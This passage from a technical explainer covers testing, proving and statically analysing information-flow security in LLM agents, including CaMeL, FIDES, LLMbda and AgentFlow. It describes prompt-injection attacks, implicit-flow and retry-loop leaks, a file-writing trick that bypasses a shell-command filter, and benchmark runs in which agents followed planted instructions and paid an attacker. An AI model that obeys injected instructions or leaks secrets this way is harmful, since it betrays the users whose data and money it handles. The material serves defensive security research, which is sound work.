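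They then tested a more realistic machine, with registers and memory that programs can allocate as they run. They planted faults by removing a label or a check from one rule, or by attaching a label in the wrong place. Their best method found all of the faults, in about 60 milliseconds on average. Because they knew which faults they had planted, they could measure the share each method caught, which was not possible in the experiments on health-record systems. However, all the planted faults were inside the machine's rules, so nothing in the experiment resembled the nightly script that copies Alice's budget from outside the agent.

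Finally, they proved noninterference for this machine using Coq, a program that checks proofs. While doing the proof, they found no further errors in the rules, which is good evidence for the testing. But they also found a serious flaw in their definition of which call stacks an observer can tell apart. The tests had missed it because of an error in the code that generated the stacks.

The researchers also tried KLEE, a symbolic execution tool, which treats inputs as unknowns and solves for values that reach each branch. Such a tool can find the special number in the 32-bit program directly from its condition. But on the simulated machine, KLEE found only the simplest planted leak, apparently because there were too many states to explore. Another group later reported better results on the same machine with a different symbolic execution tool.

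An engineer could test an agent's label tracker in a similar way, with randomly generated replies instead of scripted ones. Such tests could run quickly and would cover replies the model rarely gives, but they could miss leaks that depend on what the real model tends to do.

### When the leak depends on the model's choice

Suppose Alice asks her agent to find out what the supplier charges. The agent can use either `read_catalogue`, which opens a price list stored on her computer, or `request_quote`, which sends the supplier a standard form with no free text. The budget is already in the conversation. The form can't include any figure from it, but the supplier can see whether a form arrives. If the model requests quotes more often when the budget is large, the supplier can learn something about the budget from each request.

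A reviewer can establish from the code that the model receives the budget before it chooses a tool, and that no check covers the choice. Whether the budget affects the choice depends on the model's weights, and no reviewer can read those billions of numbers as rules, so someone has to run the agent to find out.

A single pair of runs is useless here. Say the model requests a quote in half of all runs, whatever the budget. Two runs with different budgets will then differ half the time, although nothing leaks. Now say it requests a quote in 50% of runs with a small budget and 60% with a large one, which is a real leak. The chance that two runs differ is

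0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5,

exactly as before. The tester has to run the agent many times with each budget and compare the two rates. For the usual statistical standards, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of runs needed with each budget is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385.

At ten seconds a run, the comparison takes a little over two hours. If the rates were 50% and 51%, it would need about 39,000 runs per budget, which would take nine days in total. In both cases, the result applies only to the two budgets and one request tested.

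The definition of noninterference has to change in the same way. For an agent with a random model, Garby and colleagues start from the standard probabilistic form, in which every observable output must be equally likely under both secrets:

Pr[P(s₁, p) = o] = Pr[P(s₂, p) = o] for every output o.

A system can leak a secret even if the same outputs are possible whatever the secret is. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit h, without specifying how it chooses. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 for either value of h. But if the system picks among the three options with equal probability, it outputs 1 two-thirds of the time when h is 1 and one-third of the time when h is 0. Anyone who can run it a few dozen times can infer h from how often it outputs 1. Also, no finite number of runs can show that a system violates the weaker requirement that the same outputs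 be possible, because an output that has not yet appeared under one secret might appear on the next run.

A tester might try to remove the noise by giving both runs the same random numbers. This makes a secret's influence easy to see, but it can raise a false alarm. For example, a program might flip a fair coin and publish a secret bit unchanged on heads and reversed on tails. If both runs use the same flip, changing the secret always changes the output. But an outsider who can't see the coin learns nothing about the secret, because outputs of 0 and 1 are equally likely whichever value the secret has.

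Blocked runs can also leak information. Suppose an agent answers "yes" and "no" equally often when the budget is small. When the budget is large, a security check stops the agent whenever it is about to answer "no", so an outsider sees "yes" half the time and silence otherwise. Garby and colleagues' termination-insensitive definition accepts this, because letting the blocked runs finish could make the two cases identical. They prove that the difference such a definition can let through, measured as half the sum of the differences in probability over all finished outputs, is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. In this example the limit is (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25, and the difference equals it. An outsider who can recognise silence learns more than this figure suggests, so a tester should record a blocked run as a separate outcome instead of discarding it.

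### Why a careful reader must sometimes be wrong

Reading has limits of its own, and one of them is mathematical. Consider a program with two steps:

```
run(Q)
publish(secret)
```

Here Q can be any program that neither uses the secret nor publishes anything. The secret gets out if and only if Q finishes. An analyser that was right about every program of this form could therefore determine whether any given Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that, so any analyser that always gives an answer must be wrong about some programs.

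The designer of an analyser can choose which kinds of mistakes it makes. A sound analyser never clears a program that leaks, so all its mistakes are false alarms. Other analysers miss some leaks in order to raise fewer false alarms, or return an undecided result for some programs. An AI reviewer is also a program, so the same limit applies to it.

Ordinary label tracking raises a false alarm on `publish(secret - secret)`, which always publishes 0, because it marks the result secret when the inputs are secret. An engineer can add an exception for subtracting a value from itself, but Turing's result implies that no collection of such exceptions can remove every false alarm without also missing some leaks. Real computers have finite memory, so an analyser could in principle examine every state they can reach, but this would take impractically long, as in Dijkstra's 30,000-year example.

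Testers face the same limit. Hriţcu and colleagues wanted to generate only programs that would not crash, but they note that for more interesting machines no procedure can decide in general whether a program will crash. Their generator had to execute the instructions and look a couple of steps ahead.

Turing's proof doesn't show how common false alarms will be, and their share varied enormously in the experiments on health-record systems. For agents, the share depends heavily on how the analyser treats the model. A sound analyser with no information about the weights must treat the budget as something that could affect any choice the model makes, so it will flag `request_quote` even if the budget has no effect on this particular model's choices. The same alarm would be correct if someone replaced the model with one whose choices did depend on the budget.

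## What did reading, running and proof each reveal about CaMeL?

Garby and colleagues read the code of CaMeL, an agent design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, and found two leaks that a standard set of attacks did not reveal. When they ran those attacks, they found a way around the design that was not in CaMeL's own code, because the model wrote it during the run. They also built a similar system and proved that it keeps secrets out of public outputs, except for what an outsider can learn from a run that never finishes. Two attacks on that system still succeeded.

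### From a request to a checked program

CaMeL builds on the dual-model pattern, which separates planning from reading untrusted text but still lets an attacker choose an email's recipient if Alice tells the agent to use the address in the supplier's note. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how CaMeL closes this gap. Suppose Alice asks the agent to send a meeting reminder to the address in the note. The planning model sees only her request and turns it into a short program:

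```
note = read_file("supplier_note.txt")
address = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the supplier's email address in this note", note,
    output_schema=EmailStr)
send_email(recipient=address, subject="Meeting tomorrow",
           body="A reminder about our meeting tomorrow.")
```

CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which accepts a restricted form of Python and executes the code piece by piece. This lets it attach labels, called capabilities, to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. The note is untrusted, so the `address` that the quarantined model took from it is untrusted too, even if it is correct. The subject and body are trusted because they come from the planner.

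Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy. One policy might always allow `read_file`, while another allows `send_email` only if the recipient is trusted. The second policy would stop the call above, and the agent could ask Alice to approve the address. Somebody has to write and maintain these policies, and Willison worries that users who see too many approval requests will start saying yes to everything.

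CaMeL's security rests on an interpreter and a set of policies, which a reviewer can read, but the choice of Python makes them harder to review. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python's dynamic typing, reflection (code that inspects or changes its own structure) and exceptions (errors that make a program jump elsewhere) hinder static analysis and rule out strong guarantees about information flow. It proposes a smaller language with bounded loops and simple conditionals.

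### The branch that does not run

A program can leak a secret without copying it. If it sets a variable to `False` only when a secret condition holds, the variable reveals something about the secret, even though `False` is a constant. Researchers call this an implicit flow. An interpreter can catch part of it by labeling as secret any variable assigned in a branch that depends on a secret. But when the program skips the branch, the variable keeps its old label, and CaMeL's interpreter lacks the extra check needed for that case.

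A short program is enough to show the problem. Let `secret` be true if Alice's budget exceeds 50,000.

```
a = True
b = True
if secret:
    a = False
if a:
    b = False
publish(b)
```

| Step | Budget above 50,000 | Budget of 50,000 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `a` and `b` are True and public | `a` and `b` are True and public |
| `if secret` | Runs: `a` becomes False and secret | Skipped: `a` stays True and public |
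| `if a` | Skipped: `b` stays True and public | Runs: `b` becomes False and stays public, because `a` is public |
| `publish(b)` | Publishes True | Publishes False |

In both runs `b` equals the secret and carries a public label, so a policy check on `publish` would pass. A program could publish the whole budget by using a pair of conditionals for each binary digit. Twenty pairs would be enough for any whole number up to about a million.

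This problem is much older than language models. Fenton studied a machine that tracks labels while a program runs in *Memoryless Subsystems* (1974), and Denning discussed implicit flows in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). In 1977, Denning and Denning proposed checking the program's text before it runs, when both branches can be analysed. For checks made during a run, Thomas Austin and Cormac Flanagan described a standard remedy in 2009, which is to stop the program when it tries to change a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. In the table, the run with the larger budget would stop at `a = False`. An outsider who can tell that it stopped still learns one bit, but the program can't leak a second.

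An attacker who can only edit the supplier's note can't insert these lines into the plan, because the planner never reads the note. The leak therefore matters if an ordinary plan happens to contain lines like these, or if something else influences the planner.

A paired-run test of the interpreter on this program would have exposed the leak. A code planted in the budget would not have exposed it, because only the word True or False gets out. Generating random programs, as Hriţcu and colleagues do, could also find the leak if the generator often uses a variable set in one conditional as the condition of the next. A reviewer who knows Fenton's problem can check how the interpreter handles skipped branches.

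### A retry loop outside the interpreter

Programs written by a model often fail on the first attempt, and CaMeL then gives the planner an error message and asks for a new program. This retry loop runs outside the interpreter, so each new program starts with clean labels, even though the planner wrote it in response to an error that may depend on secret or untrusted data.

Suppose Alice asks the agent to plan a visit to the supplier, and the first program looks for a travel line in her budget. If there isn't one, the program fails, and the planner writes another that emails the supplier to ask what travel would cost. The supplier receives this question only if the budget has no travel line. Every label in the second program is correct because that program never reads the budget, but the information that the line is missing still reached the supplier through the planner.

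CaMeL's designers acknowledge the risk and censor the error messages, but Garby and colleagues note that this provides no formal guarantee. Censoring a message also doesn't hide the fact that an error occurred. Each failure reveals the answer to one yes-or-no question, and the loop then allows another program to run, which can reveal the next answer. Security definitions that ignore whether a program finishes are easier to defend when nothing runs after a failure, but in CaMeL a failure leads to a new program whose emails an outsider can read.

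A paired-run test of the interpreter alone would miss this leak, because each program passes separately. The tester has to run the whole system, including the loop, once with a budget that has a travel line and once with a budget that doesn't, and compare all emails sent across all attempts in the two runs. A scripted planner that sends the second program whenever it receives an error would make the result repeatable. A reviewer who reads only the interpreter could also miss the leak.

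Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into a text string produces a string that is labelled trusted. An attacker's account number would lose its untrusted label if the program placed it in the sentence "Pay this account". This is the easiest of the three faults to test for, because the tester only has to build one string this way and inspect its label.

They say that such unexpected label rules "could be regarded as bugs". Their caution is reasonable because CaMeL has no formal definition of how labels should spread. Its Python code is the only full statement of the rules, so a reviewer can't tell whether a fault is an implementation bug or a design flaw by comparing the code with an intended design.

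The public code has probably not changed since. In May 2026, SourcePulse's *camel-prompt-injection*, a summary of the code repository, listed the last change as 11 months earlier. It described the code as a research artefact with no planned maintenance or bug fixes and an interpreter that might contain bugs.

### What the attacks found

Garby and colleagues also ran CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, which has 16 user tasks and nine attacks on each, or 144 combinations. They planned three runs of each combination for each model, with the policies on and off, but some runs did not finish.

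The combinations fall into two groups. In 97, the attack needs tool calls or file reads that should never appear in a plan for the user's task. For example, an attack that needs `send_money` should fail if the user only asked for a summary of recent payments. In the other 47, the legitimate plan already contains what the attacker needs. The table shows how many tasks the agent completed without an attack, and how many of the completed attack runs it resisted.

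| CaMeL setup | Tasks completed | Resisted when the plan should lack the needed calls | Resisted when the plan could contain them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, policies off | 32 of 48 | 98 of 99 | 141 of 141 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 34 of 48 | 240 of 241 | 138 of 141 |
| GPT-5.2, policies on | 18 of 48 | 97 of 97 | 134 of 134 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 18 of 48 | 216 of 216 | 141 of 141 |

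Without policies, five attacks succeeded in 622 completed runs. Two of these, one with each model, came from the group where the pattern alone should have stopped the attack. In both, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner couldn't see the file, so it wrote a loop that went through the instructions and called whichever tool each one required. The attacker's text then determined which tools were called, as it would have in an agent that doesn't separate planning from reading.

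No one could have found this loop by reading CaMeL's source code, because the model wrote the loop during the run. A reviewer might have predicted that such requests would cause trouble, but running the system showed how the planner handled them.

With policies on, none of the 588 completed attack runs succeeded, but the agent finished only 37.5% of the tasks, compared with 67% and 71% without policies. Each percentage comes from 16 different tasks and has a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points. The interpreter that blocked all 588 attacks also had the faults that Garby and colleagues found by reading it. The attacks try to make the agent take a harmful action, such as sending money to the attacker, and the benchmark checks whether the agent did so. It doesn't repeat a task with a different secret to see whether an outsider could tell the difference.

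### Leaks that FIDES allows on purpose

FIDES, the system from Costa and colleagues, permits some implicit flows by design. It guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Under explicit secrecy, replaying one run's exact tool calls with a different secret must give the same public results, even if the agent would have chosen different calls with that secret.

Explicit secrecy therefore allows the leak through `request_quote`. Replaying the call with a different budget sends the supplier the same standard form, even if the agent sent the form because of the budget. The program with two conditionals also satisfies explicit secrecy, because every assignment in it is a constant once the choice of branches is fixed.

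Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy because they think full noninterference would essentially ban an agent from using any tool with public effects after it had called a tool that may read secrets. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, which tracks private data on phones, make the same compromise. Garby and colleagues object that explicit secrecy is weakest where a program can easily turn data into control decisions, because those decisions can then leak data efficiently.

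The second relaxation lets some untrusted data influence actions. FIDES can ask its quarantined model a question with only a few permitted answers, such as whether any of Alice's emails requests a meeting. The answer remains untrusted, but its label also records that it is a yes or a no. A policy may then let it influence an action such as creating a calendar entry, because the attacker controls only one bit. With three permitted answers, the limit is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits per question. These bits add up over repeated questions, so ten such answers allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations.

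Costa and colleagues tested FIDES and an ordinary agent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After they removed cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without policies and 21 against FIDES without policies. With policies on, no attacks succeeded against either. Policies reduced the share of tasks that FIDES completed by 4.5 to 16.2 percentage points, depending on the type of task. The researchers left the restricted answers out of this evaluation because few tasks needed them, so the results provide no evidence about how safe that relaxation is.

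A reviewer can't always tell from the code whether a relaxation of a security property is intentional. An interpreter that ignores skipped branches violates noninterference but may satisfy explicit secrecy, so the reviewer has to know which property the designers promised. A tester has to know this too, because an ordinary paired-run test would fail on the `request_quote` leak in FIDES, while a test that replays fixed calls would pass.

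Even a correct relaxation can look like a mistake. Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, in which a program can deliberately mark an untrusted value as trusted. They call this endorsement. Suppose a program should endorse an answer only if it is one of three permitted words. Written in the style of Python, the natural version is:

```
if answer in ["invoice", "reminder", "other"]:
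    answer = endorse(answer)
```

This looks safe because it checks before it trusts. In LLMbda, though, it has no effect. The condition reads an untrusted value, so everything inside the branch counts as untrusted, including the endorsed answer. The version that works does things in the opposite order:

```
copy = endorse(answer)
if copy in ["invoice", "reminder", "other"]:
    answer = copy
```

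The program marks a copy of the attacker's text as trusted before checking it, but uses that copy only if it is one of the three words. Otherwise `answer` keeps its untrusted label, and later checks will reject it. A reviewer could easily mistake the early trusted label for a flaw.

### A theorem about every program

The LLMbda interpreter is written in Lean, a language for writing both programs and computer-checked proofs. Garby and colleagues proved that every LLMbda program, including those a model writes while the agent is running, satisfies their termination-insensitive form of noninterference for systems with random outputs.

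The proof uses a second, imaginary interpreter. Whenever a computation acquires a secret label, this interpreter skips it and puts an empty value in its place. It never looks at a secret, so its public outputs have the same probabilities, ω, whatever the secrets are. Skipping work also means that it finishes at least as often as the real interpreter. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the probabilities of the real public outputs under two different secrets, then for every output o

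μ₁(o) ≤ ω(o) and μ₂(o) ≤ ω(o).

The probabilities in ω add up to at most 1, so if the real program always finishes under both secrets, μ₁ and μ₂ must both equal ω, and an outsider learns nothing. μ₁ and μ₂ can differ only because of runs that fail to finish. The researchers first tried a definition that compared only the finished runs, but it was incorrect. As with Hriţcu and colleagues' proof, the formal work checked the mechanism and also exposed a mistake in the definition of security.

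LLMbda prevents the skipped-branch leak from repeating by stopping a program that tries to change a public conversation inside a secret branch. A retry loop has to be part of the LLMbda program, so the labels on an error carry over to the next attempt. One failure involving untrusted data would then leave every later attempt untrusted too, which is a practical problem.

Their test agent, Randori, avoids this by first trying out its program on made-up bank data, where `read_file` returns a placeholder and `send_money` does nothing. The errors contain no real data, so the agent can safely learn from them. Once a program works, the planner writes a final version to run on the real account. The agent can't repair that version if it fails, and the trial runs don't report label violations, so some plans fail only on the real data.

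The theorem doesn't require the model to behave well. Even if an attacker completely controlled the planner, a plan without endorsements could not get past the checks. But the developer must label the data sources correctly and keep a check at every sensitive tool. The researchers also treat all data sources as part of the program, which they list as a limitation. The proof doesn't cover the code that contacts the language model over the network, and it assumes that replies follow fixed probabilities for each conversation.

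### Two payments that the theorem does not cover

Randori was tested against the same 144 banking attacks three times with each of three models, for a total of 1,296 runs. Two attacks succeeded, both with GPT-5.2 and both on the same task. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent endorsed the attacker's details and paid the attacker.

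The interpreter did what the theorem requires. When a program uses endorsement, the theorem still guarantees that secrets don't leak, whatever untrusted data an attacker supplies. It no longer guarantees that untrusted data can't influence actions, because endorsement exists to allow that influence. The labels could not distinguish the attacker's payment request from a genuine one, since both would arrive in the same untrusted file. Without endorsement, the interpreter blocks the attack but also blocks the payment the user wanted. Removing endorsement reduced the number of completed tasks from 36 to 30 out of 48 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

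According to Garby and colleagues, an attack of the same kind succeeded in CaMeL's own evaluation, but CaMeL's designers considered it outside the threats they meant to stop. A person who receives a forged invoice faces a similar problem, and one remedy is to ask the user to confirm the payment.

With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 tasks without attacks, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. The comparison somewhat favors Randori, because it used less strict policies than CaMeL and allowed its planner to make endorsements.

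### Bugs at the edges of verified systems

Systems with proofs can still fail where they interact with things the proofs don't cover. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers and came with computer-checked proofs. The researchers read the code and documentation to work out what each system assumed, then tested their suspicions with tools that disrupted the network and file system.

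The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unproved code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools, and two of those could make a tool accept an incorrect program. The remaining two bugs were in specifications. The researchers found none in the verified protocols in more than eight months of searching. *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) later described the bugs as faults in the specifications and proofs, which doesn't match this count.

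Many of the shim-layer bugs came from simple assumptions. Verdi's server was written as if a single network read would return a client's whole request, so it crashed when only part of one arrived. Chapar relied on the network not to lose or duplicate messages, but used a protocol that can do both. In another Verdi bug, a client could hide a second command after a line break inside a data key. The server executed the hidden command, and later client requests returned the wrong values. Like prompt injection, this attack worked because the system treated data as an instruction.

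LLMbda's guarantee has similar limits. A layer of Python code passes each AgentDojo task to the interpreter and copies the results back, and a deployed system would also need code to connect the agent to real files and bank accounts. The nightly script that copies Alice's budget into a file with a public label would defeat the protection without contradicting the theorem, because the developer's labels would be wrong.

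Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit in response to their findings that tests the connections between the verified components and everything else, but not the components themselves. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs, missing one in a specification, one in a verification tool and one in the shim layer.

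## How does reading code reveal missing dependencies?

Reading an agent's code can reveal dependencies that its designer overlooked, but only if the reader knows the framework it uses. An agent framework is a library that supplies the loop, the memory and a way to declare tools. It connects the agent's parts while the program runs, so few of these connections appear as function calls in the developer's own code. AgentFlow, a static-analysis program from July 2026, has rules for five frameworks. When its developers ran it on 5,399 agent programs, it reported risky paths from prompts to tools in 238. They checked 100 reports by hand and rejected 27, although the path was real in 25 of those.

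### Connections that are not function calls

Static analysers usually start from a call graph, a map of which functions in a program may call which others. AgentFlow's developers illustrate the trouble with a small program written with OpenAI's Agents SDK, shortened here:

```
@function_tool
def web_search(query): ...

send_email = HostedMCPTool(require_approval="always", ...)

ops_agent = Agent(tools=[send_email], ...)
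research_agent = Agent(tools=[web_search],
                       handoffs=[handoff(ops_agent)], ...)

memory = SQLiteSession("ResearchMem", "mem.db")
Runner.run(research_agent, user_input, session=memory)
```

One agent searches the web and the other can send email. No line here calls `web_search`, `send_email` or `ops_agent`. The `@function_tool` decorator registers the function below it with the framework. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) traces how LangChain, LangGraph and LlamaIndex then run tools. Each keeps a table of tools, looks up the name the model produced, and runs the matching tool with the model's arguments. The name doesn't exist until the model replies, so a call graph built from the code can't include the call.

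A handoff passes the task from one agent to another. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, a page of the SDK's documentation, the framework presents each handoff to the model as a tool, with a name like `transfer_to_refund_agent`. The new agent then sees the whole conversation so far, unless the developer adds a filter. Sessions also link agents, but less visibly. According to OpenAI's *Sessions*, the framework loads the stored history before each run and saves everything new afterwards, including tool calls. Two agents that share a session therefore read the same history, even if neither agent's code refers to the other.

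Tools can also depend on each other through files. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li et al., 2026) describes an MCP server with one tool that writes files and another that runs shell commands but rejects dangerous ones such as `rm`. An attacker can use the first tool to write the forbidden command into a script and the second to run the script, because the check covers only the command's text, not the script's contents. A call graph built from the complete source of both tools would still show no edge between them.

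Call-graph tools also issue no warning about the gaps left by constructs they can't model, according to *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (2026). The paper's proposed remedy begins with running programs and looking for calls missing from the static graph.

### How AgentFlow builds its graph

AgentFlow replaces the call graph with an agent dependency graph, which has three kinds of edge. Its nodes are agents, prompts, models, capabilities (mostly tools), memory states and control policies, such as a rule requiring human approval.

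| Kind of edge | What it records | Edges in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Which parts belong to which agent | The research agent has `web_search` and the session; the ops agent has `send_email` |
| Control flow | What may run next | The research agent may call `web_search` or hand over to the ops agent, which may call `send_email` after approval |
| Data flow | Where information may travel | Search results may reach the research agent, its messages may reach the ops agent, and the ops agent's text may reach `send_email` |

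To build the graph, AgentFlow first looks for the 143 constructs it has rules for. It then resolves names, tracing the entry `send_email` in the ops agent's tool list to the line that defined it as a remote tool with an approval rule. Next, it writes facts such as "the ops agent may call SendEmail" and "the research agent may transfer to the ops agent". It turns these into edges inside each agent and then adds the edges between agents. If one agent writes to a memory state and another reads from it, AgentFlow adds a data path through the memory.

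By design, AgentFlow includes every path that the program's structure and the framework's rules permit. It doesn't remove any edges when a prompt tells the research agent never to hand over untrusted material, because the model may not follow the prompt. Where a framework lets an agent choose among several successors, AgentFlow adds an edge to each one it can list.

### From a web page to an email

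In the example, the path from web content to email has three data edges:

`web_search` → research agent → ops agent → `send_email`

The first edge carries the search results into the research agent's conversation. The handoff carries that conversation to the ops agent, and the last edge carries the ops agent's output into the email's arguments. The control edges run in the same order, so the program permits the whole sequence. Text planted on a web page could therefore influence an email sent by an agent with no web access.

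A designer who thought of the ops agent as purely internal might have labelled its conversation trusted, leaving the second edge out of the design. A reviewer can look for other missing dependencies by comparing the edges recovered from the code with the designer's list of what each agent and tool may read.

The graph also helps the reviewer assess a repair. The SDK has a ready-made filter that removes tool calls from the history during a handoff, which would keep the raw web page from the ops agent. But it might not remove the research agent's summary of the page, which could repeat the planted line. If the developer later started the ops agent with the same session, the stored history would reach it without any handoff.

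AgentFlow places the approval rule on the control edge into `send_email`, so here a person would have to approve each email. Reading the code also helps to check this safeguard, because a single setting turns it on or off. In the JavaScript version of the SDK, approval for remote tools of this kind is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*.

AgentFlow's published query for prompt-to-tool risks starts from prompts and instructions. It looks for an agent that this text can influence and a sensitive tool that the same agent can run, and it requires a data edge from the agent into the tool's arguments. A reviewer looking specifically for attacks from web pages would start the same search from `web_search`.

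### What it found in 5,399 programs

AgentFlow's developers first compared it with two simpler tools, Agentic Radar and Agent-Wiz, which mainly read the workflow that a program declares explicitly. The comparison used 60 programs, 20 from each of three frameworks that all the tools support.

| Tool | Programs analysed | Median nodes | Median edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | 59 | 17 | 28 |
| Agent-Wiz | 60 | 4 | 0 |
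| Agentic Radar | 31 | 2.5 | 2 |

A bigger graph isn't necessarily more accurate, especially when its builders chose to include every permitted path. The kinds of connections each tool records matter more than the median graph sizes. AgentFlow recovered 1,222 data-flow edges in these programs. The other two tools don't record data flow at all, so neither could have produced the path from web page to email.

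The larger run covered 5,399 Python projects from GitHub, with a median analysis time of 14 seconds. AgentFlow flagged 238 of them (4.4%), with 4,357 separate findings. In 129 of the flagged projects, the text could reach a tool that sends something outside; in 74, a tool that accesses files; in 42, a database query; and in 41, a tool that runs commands or code. Some projects appear in more than one of these counts.

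AgentFlow flagged 14% of OpenAI SDK projects (63 of 442), 3.5% of LangChain and LangGraph projects (133 of 3,823) and 1% of CrewAI projects (10 of 947). It has rules for 48 constructs in the OpenAI SDK, 27 in LangChain and LangGraph and 15 in CrewAI, so some of this variation may come from the analyser rather than the programs. The number of constructs covered can't explain all of it, since AgentFlow flagged 18% of LlamaIndex projects with rules for only 22 constructs.

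Two of the developers read the source code behind 100 reports and judged that 73 were real vulnerabilities. In 25 of the 27 false reports, the path was valid but led to a tool the developers considered harmless: 13 of these tools could only read files, seven could only read a database, and five were restricted calculators. AgentFlow therefore found a real dependency in 98 of the 100 cases, and most of its errors concerned what the tool at the end of the path could do.

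The file reads may not all be harmless, though, since `read_file` is where the leak in Alice's agent begins.

The developers also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report, and found nine missed risks. That rate is low, but across 5,000 such agents it would mean about 450 missed risks. The causes included custom command wrappers, tools attached at runtime, and some of LangGraph's ways of passing state.

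### Three meanings of "confirmed"

The developers confirmed the 73 vulnerabilities only by reading, so these are not validated findings. Zha and colleagues went further with SCAN-MCP, an analyser that uses a language model to propose links between a server's tools, then screens those links with fixed checks. In a sample of 100 servers, analysts reproduced the predicted effect in a sandbox for 19 of 20 reported tool chains. When they ran the final tool without the earlier steps, the effect appeared in none of the 19 cases, which is good evidence that the dependency was real.

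Even a reproduced effect may be acceptable behaviour. In *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, Cui (2026) collected 22 sensitive behaviours from 13 agent repositories, all of which occurred under controlled conditions. Only one met the criteria for a vulnerability, and one was still awaiting a decision. The other 20 had protections or limits on use that made them acceptable under the conditions tested. Cui did not choose the 22 at random, so they can't be used to estimate a general rate of false alarms, but they show that a person may still have to make most of the security judgement after a tool correctly identifies a dependency.

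AgentFlow would probably raise this kind of false alarm on code with a label check like the one in FIDES. It has rules for the approval settings that frameworks provide, but its developers say it handles custom structures less well. It could report the path to `send_email` and miss the custom check that blocks that path.

### Where the code runs out

The `send_email` tool in the example runs on someone else's server. OpenAI's service contacts that server directly, so the developer's program doesn't contain the request. A reviewer can see the tool's name, its address and its approval setting, but not whether the server keeps a copy of each message or passes it on. Some servers can also change their list of tools between runs. Cui's analyser, AgentSecGraph, found where the input came from for 84% of operations that write files, but for only 11% of calls to external tools.

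Other dependencies are in the code, but in a form for which the analyser has no rules. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, examined 100 MCP servers in Python and 100 in JavaScript or TypeScript. They found that 54 of the Python servers and 30 of the JavaScript or TypeScript servers registered tools mainly by direct declaration, such as a decorator. In another 32 Python servers and 12 JavaScript or TypeScript servers, they found custom or mixed methods, or no pattern they recognised on a quick pass. Their analyser covers 10 ways of publishing a tool and 16 ways of directing a call to it, and it found 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities. An analyser with no rules for a language may find nothing in code written in it. The static analyser in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) missed all seven JavaScript servers in a set of nine deliberately vulnerable servers.

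Code also doesn't show which inputs affect a model's output, so AgentFlow's graph assumes that every input may. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 12–14% of the values inserted into prompts had no visible effect on the output, so this cautious assumption was usually right for a single call. A value that the model ignored in one call may still matter in the next, particularly if an attacker has rewritten it. The Sightline tool uses the model's internal attention to discard roughly half of the unnecessary links while missing about 1% of the real ones, but it needs a recorded call and can't work from code alone.

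The graph also can't show which permitted paths an agent will take. In ordinary use, the research agent might never hand over after a web search, and a developer can supply a function that switches the handoff on or off during a run. Such a path isn't necessarily a false alarm, because an attacker may be able to steer the model onto it. AgentFlow's developers suggest giving its paths to a fuzzer, which would try to make a running agent follow them.

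## How does running an agent reveal hidden data paths?

A tester can reveal a hidden data path by planting recognisable data at the source, making the agent carry out every step in between, and finding that data at the sink. Choosing the steps is the hard part, because an agent with many tools has far more possible sequences of calls than anyone could run. Two tools from 2026, ChainFuzzer and AgentRaft, therefore analyse the agent's tools first and run only the sequences that look risky. A third, NeuroTaint, searches recordings of past runs.

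### A label lost in a note

Suppose Alice's agent has four tools: `read_mail`, `save_note`, `read_note` and `send_email`. Bob emails Alice the highest price their company would pay a supplier, and the agent labels the email so that only Alice and Bob may read it. Alice asks the agent to save the main points as a note. A week later, having forgotten that her notes on the supplier include the price, she asks the agent to send them to Carol, who works for the supplier.

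The label check before `send_email` ought to stop this. But the two note tools work as follows:

```
def save_note(name, value):
    notes[name] = value.text

def read_note(name):
    return Labelled(notes[name], PUBLIC)
```

`save_note` stores the words and drops the label. `read_note` then labels every note public, because the designer assumed notes would hold only things Alice was happy to share. The check receives a value labeled public, so Carol gets the price.

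A developer who tests each tool separately will see nothing wrong.

| Unit test | Result |
|---|---|
| `read_mail` gives Bob's mail the right label | Pass |
| `save_note` stores the text it receives | Pass |
| `read_note` returns the stored text with a public label | Pass |
| `send_email` refuses to send Carol a value labelled for Alice and Bob only | Pass |

The third test even treats the flaw as correct behaviour, since its author shared the designer's assumption.

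An integration test can find the leak even if the tester never questions that assumption. The tester puts a random code in Bob's mail and scripts the model's replies so that the agent reads the mail, saves a note, reads it back and emails it to Carol. The code then appears in the outgoing email. The tester needs to know only that Bob's mail must never reach Carol, but also has to pick a sequence of calls that goes through the notes. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* recommends recording each run as a trace, and here the trace would show the label disappearing between the second and third calls.

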